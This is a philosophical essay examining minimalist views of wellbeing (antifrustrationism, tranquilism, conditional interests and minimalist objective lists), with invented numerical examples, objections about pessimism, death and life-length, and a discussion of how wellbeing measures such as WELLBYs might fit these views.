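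An ordinary preference theorist will deny that there is no reason to choose A over C. Since this is the point in dispute, the derivation gives her little reason to change her mind. Even someone who accepts that there is no such reason can object to the assumption that permissible options are always better than impermissible ones. Joe Horton describes a case in which a bystander can save two children from a collapsing building, but only by losing both arms. It is permissible to save neither, since the sacrifice is so large, and it is permissible to save both. But it seems wrong to make the sacrifice and save only one child when saving the other would require no further sacrifice. Yet saving one is surely better for the children than saving none. If an impermissible option can be better than a permissible one, the derivation doesn't establish whether C is better than B.

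St. Jules also argues, more directly, that a foreseeable frustration is a reason against creating a preference, just as someone who knows she will break a promise has a reason not to make it. That seems right, but an ordinary preference theorist agrees that frustration is bad and only adds that satisfaction is good.

### The charge of pessimism

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*, an outdated page of research questions, ranks critiques by Gustaf Arrhenius and Nils Holtug among the most interesting. In *On the value of coming into existence* (2001), Holtug argues that existing can be better for a person than never existing. Antifrustrationism rules this out. Dietz points out that, on this view, even a perfectly satisfied life is no better for someone than never having been born, and a single unsatisfied desire makes it worse. Fehige accepts this, but few philosophers have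 followed him.

The problem also arises when we compare two existing people, so it doesn't depend on comparisons with nonexistence, which some philosophers think make no sense. Suppose two people each have one frustrated preference with a strength of 1. One of them has no other preferences. The other also wanted love, work and adventure, with a combined strength of 1,000, and got all of it. Under antifrustrationism, both score −1. This is the most serious objection to the view, because most people would readily say that the second person's life went better.

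The best reply explains the intuition without accepting it. *Critique of MacAskill's “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* argues that examples about happy children may only show how bad it is to thwart the interests of children who already exist. Likewise, the second person has far more to lose than the first. Taking away her love, work and adventure would put her at −1,001, so an antifrustrationist has strong reasons to protect what she has, and people who imagine her life may be responding to how bad that loss would be. If the first person is anything like a real human being, she would also want a richer life if she fully represented one, so in Fehige's sense she has many more frustrated preferences than the description allows. Both points make the verdict easier to accept, but if the first person really wouldn't care for anything more, antifrustrationists still have to call the two lives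 equally good.

Someone could soften the theory by letting satisfied preferences cancel frustrated ones without ever raising the total above zero:

*W* = min(0, *P* − 2*F*)

The second person would then score 0 and the first −1. In related work, Nebel's *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence* uses conditional goods to explain how a miserable life could be worse than none although a happy life is not better. But the formula behind these scores isn't minimalist, because it lets satisfied preferences make up for frustrations that they do nothing to relieve. Minimalists object to the offsetting premise for the same reason.

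### Conditional interests

Many people think there is a reason not to create someone who would be miserable, but no reason to create someone just because she would be happy. According to Johann Frick, this is puzzling only if wellbeing is something to promote, since creating a happy person would then promote it just as well as making an existing person happier. He holds instead that reasons to improve a person's life are conditional on her existing, much as the reason to keep a promise is conditional on having made it.

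Frick can still object to creating miserable people. In a footnote that *Against Conditional Beneficence* quotes, he explains that a reason for a person's sake against bringing about a world requires only that she exist in that world. The miserable person would exist in it, whereas nobody has missed out in a world without the happy person. But the post calls Frick's central objection a straw man, because even a utilitarian can care about happiness for the sake of the people who have it.

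Ajantaival turns this into a view of wellbeing by analogy with Fehige. He says that just as Fehige wants fewer frustrated preferences, we can understand Frick as wanting fewer violated interests. On this reading, we have reason to satisfy an existing interest, but no reason to create a new one in order to satisfy it.

This goes further than Frick's argument. His condition is that the *person* exists. Once she does, he can accept that some things are good for her in themselves and that she is better off with more of them. To reach minimalism, Ajantaival has to apply the condition again, to each of her interests separately. Someone could easily accept the condition for people but not for interests. They could say that nobody has a reason to create a child so that she can love music, but that teaching music to an existing child enriches her life. Frick's account is therefore more a model for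 a minimalist view than an argument for one.

Interests have an advantage over preferences. A baby has an interest in a vaccination that she would scream to avoid, and a view based on interests can account for this without appealing to what she would prefer if she understood medicine. But such a view needs an account of when a being has an interest. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Note on Pummer's “Worseness of Nonexistence”* finds it strange that a being should go, at some point, from having no interest at all in continued existence to having one. Letting interests grow gradually in strength helps, though a theorist would still have to explain what makes them grow.

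### Minimalist objective lists

An objective list theorist can be a minimalist without appealing to preferences. In *Minimalist versions of objective list theories of wellbeing*, Vinding keeps roughly the usual list but describes each item as the absence of something bad. On this view, a lack of autonomy makes a person's life worse, and full autonomy only brings it up to an unproblematic level. Virtue may be just the absence of vice. Ajantaival's examples of objective bads include ignorance, false beliefs, poor health, unfinished life projects, exploitation and manipulation. Vinding says that objective list theories are not necessarily the ones he finds most plausible, but that the minimalist versions are arguably the most plausible of them.

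A sceptic will suspect that Ajantaival has only moved the zero point on the scale of wellbeing. Suppose that autonomy, health and knowledge each have a level from 0 to 10. An ordinary theorist adds up the levels, so a person with 8, 6 and 7 scores 21. A minimalist adds up the shortfalls from 10 and gets −9. The two totals always differ by 30, so the theorists agree on how much any change in her life benefits or harms her, including trade-offs. If she gives up two points of autonomy for three of health, both say that she gains one point. The ordinary theorist describes this as a good that outweighs a bad, while the minimalist describes it as a smaller bad in place of a larger one.

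The sceptic is therefore right about a fixed list with fixed upper limits, but the ordinary and minimalist lists do differ in three kinds of comparison. One is between lives of different lengths. If the theorist scores each year separately, another year at 8, 6 and 7 out of 10 adds 21 on the ordinary list and subtracts 9 on the minimalist one, unless dying early is itself on the list of bads. Comparisons between a life and never existing change for the same reason.

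Some goods, such as knowledge, have no obvious upper limit. When a scientist who already knows everything she needs for her life and work makes a further discovery, an ordinary theorist can say that the knowledge makes her life better. A minimalist has to decide what counts as ignorance. If it means not knowing something that matters to one's life, the discovery adds nothing, and the minimalist's list differs substantively from the ordinary one. If every unknown truth counts, the discovery helps a little, but everyone who has ever lived has been almost entirely ignorant, and no one can reach an untroubled level of knowledge.

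The remaining kind involves items that apply only to some people. A woman who starts a novel and finishes it has an achievement, which an ordinary theorist can count as a good. If the corresponding bad is an unfinished project, she does no better in this respect than a neighbour who never started anything, and unlike the neighbour, she risked leaving a project unfinished. The case parallels Kate's pill, with the novel in place of the tree. A minimalist can avoid this result by listing a lack of achievement as bad in itself, but that is another way of moving the zero.

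The kind of bad on the list also matters. Being deceived or attacked is bad on almost any view, but a theorist who listed only such things would disagree sharply with ordinary list theories, since she would give no weight to knowledge beyond the absence of deception. Listing ignorance and lack of autonomy as well would bring her closer to common sense, because she could then say that education and freedom improve nearly every actual life, but it would also make her theory harder to distinguish from the one she rejects.

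### Hybrid views

Ajantaival suggests that suffering, frustrated preferences, thwarted interests and objective bads might all count separately, which raises a problem of double counting. Suppose a doctor lies to a patient about his illness. The patient has a false belief, his preference for the truth is frustrated, the doctor has violated his autonomy, and he will also suffer if he later finds out. A hybrid theorist who counts these as four independent bads may exaggerate how badly off the patient is compared with someone who has only one kind of bad, such as a severe headache. If she decides instead that some of them are the same bad described in different ways, she needs a rule for telling which.

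Adding more kinds of bads doesn't help with the charge of pessimism either. A new satisfied preference or a finished project still contributes at most zero to every part of the total, and each further kind of bad is another way for a life to fall below zero. A theorist could avoid this by being minimalist about only some components of wellbeing, for instance by agreeing with Fehige about preferences and with hedonists about pleasure. Dietz notes that anyone who gives desires even a partial role in wellbeing has to decide whether acquiring new satisfied ones is a benefit, so the debate about Kate's pill matters to this theorist as well. She can say that the pill did not benefit Kate, but that the red tree was good for Kate if she enjoyed looking at it. This position is reasonable, but it includes an independent good, so it is no longer a minimalist view of wellbeing.

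## How do these views judge whether a life goes well?

To test theories of wellbeing on whole lives, Ajantaival compares a "rollercoaster life", which contains unbearable agony and many goods that relieve none of it, with a completely untroubled life. He gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented. The rollercoaster life, *R*, contains agony worth −100 and goods worth +150. The untroubled life, *U*, contains nothing bad and no further goods.

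| Theory | *R* | *U* |
|---|---|---|
| Offsetting (good minus bad) | 150 − 100 = +50 | 0 |
| Minimalist | −100 | 0 |

Ajantaival thinks it is hard to justify the claim that *R* is the better life for the person living it, and he counts this against the offsetting premise.

### Replies to the rollercoaster life

A hedonist can deny that *U* scores zero. Someone who never feels bored, worried or lonely is presumably content, and contentment feels good, so it might be worth +80. *U* would then beat *R* by 30 even under hedonism. Ajantaival partly invites this reply by complaining that critics describe untroubled lives as merely neutral. But *R* still wins if its goods are large enough. If they rise from 150 to 200, for example, *R* scores +100.

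She can also give severe bads more weight. If agony counts double, *R* falls to −50. A reader of the essay similarly suggested to Ajantaival that someone could accept offsetting but rate a life lower for its large swings. He replied that he could then describe another life whose goods barely outweigh its agony after the discount. With double weight, goods of 201 would be enough, and for any other finite weight there is also some amount of goods that would be enough.

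Ajantaival adds that the premise itself troubles him, since someone in the midst of unbearable agony presumably wouldn't agree to the trade. This objection isn't enough on its own, because a patient might not agree to an operation while undergoing it without anaesthetic, yet minimalists think the operation is good for her if it will spare her years of worse pain. To distinguish the two cases, they have to rely on the claim that missing a pleasure harms nobody who doesn't feel the lack, which a hedonist denies.

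The example also depends heavily on how bad the agony is. If the only bad thing in *R* is a stubbed toe worth −1, and its goods are worth +10,000, a minimalist still has to rank *U* higher, but far fewer readers will agree.

### From moments to a whole life

The scores for *R* and *U* are totals, but adding up moments is only one way to score a life. Since tranquilism evaluates only moments, a tranquilist needs a further rule to judge a whole life. She could use the total of the bads, their average, or only the worst of them. These rules give different results for three invented lives.

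| Life | Total | Average per year | Worst year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 years, each at −1 | −80 | −1 | −1 |
| 40 years, each at −1 | −40 | −1 | −1 |
| 80 years, one at −50 and the rest at 0 | −50 | −0.625 | −50 |

The 40-year life is best by the total, and the life with one terrible year is best by the average. If only the worst year counts, the two mild lives tie for best.

Both rules have awkward consequences. Under the total rule, every additional year with any discomfort makes a life worse. Under the average rule, a bad year can improve a life if the other years were worse, so someone who has suffered at −50 every year would gain from one more year at −40. In *Minimalist axiologies and positive lives*, Ajantaival (2021) mentions the same problem for populations as a reason to avoid averaging, since adding hellish lives can raise the average.

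The economist Ken Binmore attributes a version of the worst-moment rule to Epicurus. Voorhoeve (2022), in *The Pleasures of Tranquillity*, disagrees and gives the example of someone leaving a passionate but inconstant lover. The breakup may hurt more than anything in the relationship did, so the worst-moment rule implies that the person should stay, but the calm afterwards can make leaving worthwhile. Voorhoeve suggests that, for an Epicurean, the best life is one in which a person reaches tranquillity and keeps it until death, however long that takes. But he doesn't rank all other lives, and he counts pleasure as good in itself, so a minimalist can't adopt his answer unchanged.

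Ajantaival doesn't give a rule for judging a whole life in the essay. He has said that his own view tends to focus on severe bads such as torture-level suffering, which suggests comparing lives by their severe suffering first and their milder troubles second. But that priority concerns what to prevent for all beings, and he doesn't develop it into a rule for one person's life. The lack of a rule matters most when asking whether it would be good for someone to live longer. Another year at −5 makes her life worse by the total, may make it better by the average, and makes no difference by the worst-moment rule if she has already had a worse year.

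### Death and unconsciousness

Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because everything good or bad lies in sensation and death is the absence of sensation. *Epicurus on Pleasure, a Complete Life, and Death* (Voorhoeve 2018) explains that this shows at most that death isn't bad *in itself*. Death could still be bad by comparison with the life a person would otherwise have had, a view philosophers call the deprivation account. Bernard Williams compared a short life that ends before its rewards arrive with a long one full of them, and said that if the rewards are valuable, more of them is better than less.

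In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Gloor argues that tranquilism makes Epicurus's position consistent, because if no experience is good in itself, death can't deprive anyone of good experiences. He counts every form of unconsciousness, including death and never existing, as equal to the best conscious states. He admits that his definition doesn't directly cover unconscious states, since it applies to moments of experience, but he considers the extension straightforward.

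A tranquilist probably has to compare unconsciousness with experience. Otherwise, she couldn't say that a general anaesthetic is good for a patient who would be in agony without it. Once she makes the comparison, unconsciousness ranks at the top, because it contains no craving. Hedonists also need an assumption to compare the two. Gloor cites Tännsjö's point that hedonists add something to their theory when they give unconsciousness the same value as a neutral experience.

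The theories differ about a woman who could either live one more year or die painlessly now. The year would contain discomfort of −5 and pleasures of +20 that relieve none of it. She has a preference of strength 30 to live through the year and one of strength 5 to be without the discomfort. These numbers are also invented. The table adds up the bads.

| Theory | Living | Dying | Better for her |
|---|---|---|---|
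| Hedonism | 20 − 5 = +15 | 0 | living, by 15 |
| Experientialist minimalism | −5 | 0 | dying, by 5 |
| Antifrustrationism | −5 | −30 | living, by 25 |

The hedonist counts her wish to live only as far as it affects how she feels. If the pleasures were worth only 3, he would agree with the experientialist minimalist. The antifrustrationist ignores the pleasures but reaches the same verdict as the hedonist because she wishes to live.

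But the antifrustrationist's result depends on counting a preference that the woman no longer has once she is dead, as he did for the woman whose attachments someone erased. If the preference stops counting when she dies, dying scores 0 and is again better for her than living.

Another difficulty is that everyone dies eventually. Suppose she lives through the year and then dies, wanting one more year just as strongly. Her discomfort and her new frustrated wish add up to −35, against −30 if she had died at the start, because the delay added discomfort without preventing any frustration. On antifrustrationism, then, living longer benefits her only if she ends up with less frustration overall. Longer lives often would meet this condition. Voorhoeve, for example, says he strongly wants to see all his children reach their mid-twenties, which requires him to live to 70. Once he has seen them grow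 up, his death will frustrate less. But someone whose appetite for life never fades may gain nothing from extra years on this view, even though she seems to have the most to gain.

Epicurus's advice, as Voorhoeve interprets it, is to replace such wishes with safer ones, such as the wish that someone close to the children will care for them until early adulthood. A person can also make her wishes conditional. She may want to spend next year with her friends *if* she is alive, without wanting to stay alive in order to do so. Death can't frustrate this wish, so an antifrustrationist should agree that death is then no longer bad for her. If two people have equally pleasant years ahead, death could therefore be much worse for one than for the other only because they framed their wishes differently.

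In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023), Vinding says that death is bad because of the suffering and preference frustration it involves, not because sentience ends. But in his post on objective lists, he points out that a minimalist list can include premature death itself as a harm. On such a view, death may be far more harmful than it is on optimistic theories.

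It is difficult to decide how large this harm is. If the theorist counts the woman's lost year as −20 because it would have contained pleasures worth 20, living is better than dying by 15, exactly the hedonist's margin. But the theorist has then counted a missing pleasure as a bad, which looks like moving the zero point of the hedonist's scale. If the theorist instead sets the number without regard to what the year would have contained, losing a year of misery is as bad as losing a year of joy.

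### "Better for oneself" and "better overall"

*Two Puzzles* (Kraut, 2024) discusses Aristotle's remark that a virtuous person might sleep through his whole life, and that nobody would think this enviable. Experientialist minimalists who accept Gloor's extension must say that no life could be better for him if the sleep is dreamless. They must also rank eighty happy years with one stubbed toe slightly below a life of dreamless sleep. The Cyrenaics, an ancient school of hedonists, made a similar complaint when they called Epicurus's painless state "the condition of a dead man".

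Voorhoeve replies that a tranquil person has many pleasures that a corpse lacks. She is glad to be free of her old troubles and proud of having reasoned her way out of them. She also feels safe and in control, and can become fully absorbed in what she does. Minimalists can't use this reply, because they value such pleasures only for keeping disturbances away, and the sleeper has no disturbances.

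Ajantaival answers objections of this kind by distinguishing what is better for oneself from what is better overall. A sleeping person helps nobody, while a waking person may prevent a great deal of suffering. Gustaf Arrhenius objected that on Fehige's view, a year with every preference satisfied is as good as a century of the same, and better than a century with a single frustrated preference. Ajantaival replies that the imperfect century could be much more valuable overall. He separates a life's "contents" from its "roles", meaning its effects on others, and thinks a life can be worth living for its roles alone. He suspects that people asked to judge a life in isolation still count its roles without noticing. If the person really affected nobody, Ajantaival doesn't find it clearly counterintuitive to prefer the perfect year.

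A century that makes no difference to anyone is hard to imagine, but a single year is easier. A retired woman with no dependants could spend one more year in a mountain cabin, reading and walking, with an occasional backache. She would neither help nor harm anybody, and nobody would miss her. Most people would still say the year would be good for her, but on experientialist minimalism it wouldn't be. The distinction between contents and roles doesn't make this easier to accept, because her year has almost no roles.

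A life can also help others greatly while going badly for the person living it, as when captors force a woman to test a vaccine that saves thousands of lives. Ajantaival says that, on views focused on severe bads, it is roughly always good to extend a life if its total future effects reduce torture-level suffering. That rule would favour extending the captive's life however miserable she is, so she can't use it to judge whether living longer is good for her. "Worth living" can mean valuable to the person living the life or valuable to everyone, and his reply covers only the second meaning.

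Ajantaival also says that all minimalist views can support strong practical reasons against cutting lives short, because killing people destroys their positive roles and weakens norms that protect others. Gloor concedes that tranquilism has counterintuitive implications in thought experiments about killing happy people to prevent small amounts of suffering, but he says that people's goals, or reasons of cooperation, can override these implications. Both replies help explain why killing is wrong, but neither implies that death is a loss for the person who dies.

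Ajantaival turns to extra-experientialist views, on which a frustrated wish to live or a premature death can be a severe bad for someone, perhaps worse than anything else that would have happened to them. If the woman in the cabin has such a wish, or if the view counts premature death as a bad, she has a reason of her own to want the year, though the reading and walking still add nothing in themselves.

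### Measuring wellbeing

A reader asked Ajantaival whether one could use minimalist views to compare the cost-effectiveness of programmes. He suggested treating changes in wellbeing as comparisons, better or worse, without assuming any positive units. He thought some existing measures might only need reinterpreting. If someone's life satisfaction rises from 4 to 6 out of 10, a minimalist can say the shortfall has shrunk by 2 points.

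He recognised that extra years of life are harder to handle, as they are for minimalist objective lists. If death counts as 0, ten more years at 7 out of 10 add 70 points on the ordinary reading but subtract 30 on the minimalist reading. The minimalist reading therefore works for programmes that improve lives but can reverse the result for programmes that save lives.

This matters for the WELLBY, a unit that usually stands for one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. The Unjournal's *Linear WELLBYs for Comparing Interventions* (2026), a briefing for a March 2026 workshop on the unit, notes that some researchers build WELLBYs from feelings instead. It adds that the choice matters because life satisfaction captures how a person evaluates her life rather than how she feels from moment to moment.

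Ajantaival says he isn't very familiar with how researchers measure life satisfaction, but he suspects that people answer by looking at their whole lives from the outside, and that they may then give too little weight to their worst periods because they can no longer recall how those felt. Plant supports the first suspicion in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*. The usual question asks someone to rate how satisfied she is with her life overall, from 0 to 10, and Plant argues that she answers by judging her life against her own standards, not by reporting how she feels. He describes an artist who is miserable because of poverty and rejection but judges that life as a painter is better for her than accountancy would be. That judgement may raise her score even though she is no less miserable.

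An experientialist minimalist therefore has good reason to distrust a life satisfaction score, but a minimalist about preferences has less. Plant argues that life satisfaction theories of wellbeing are equivalent to a desire theory that counts only desires about one's life as a whole. If so, a low score could be a rough sign that important preferences are frustrated.

Plant, who is sympathetic to hedonism, still considers the scores useful. The question usually takes half a minute or less, while the Day Reconstruction Method, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and rate each one, takes about forty minutes. In a summary for the Happier Lives Institute, he says he hopes researchers will pay more attention to measuring happiness.

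Ajantaival would prefer something like experience sampling, in which researchers interrupt people during the day and ask about the present moment. Ideally, he says, the method would show how much people value moving up from the lowest scores, not only from 7 to 8 or from 9 to 10. A linear WELLBY gives all these steps the same value. A tranquilist would also need to change the question, perhaps to how strongly people want their current experience to be different, because a scale from unpleasant to pleasant doesn't measure craving.

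Experience sampling is less suited to his focus on torture-level suffering. If someone has one hour of agony a year, a study that follows her for a week has roughly a 1 in 52 chance of covering it, and she is unlikely to answer a questionnaire while it lasts. To measure the worst suffering, researchers would have to look for it directly, for instance by interviewing people with extremely painful illnesses soon after an attack.
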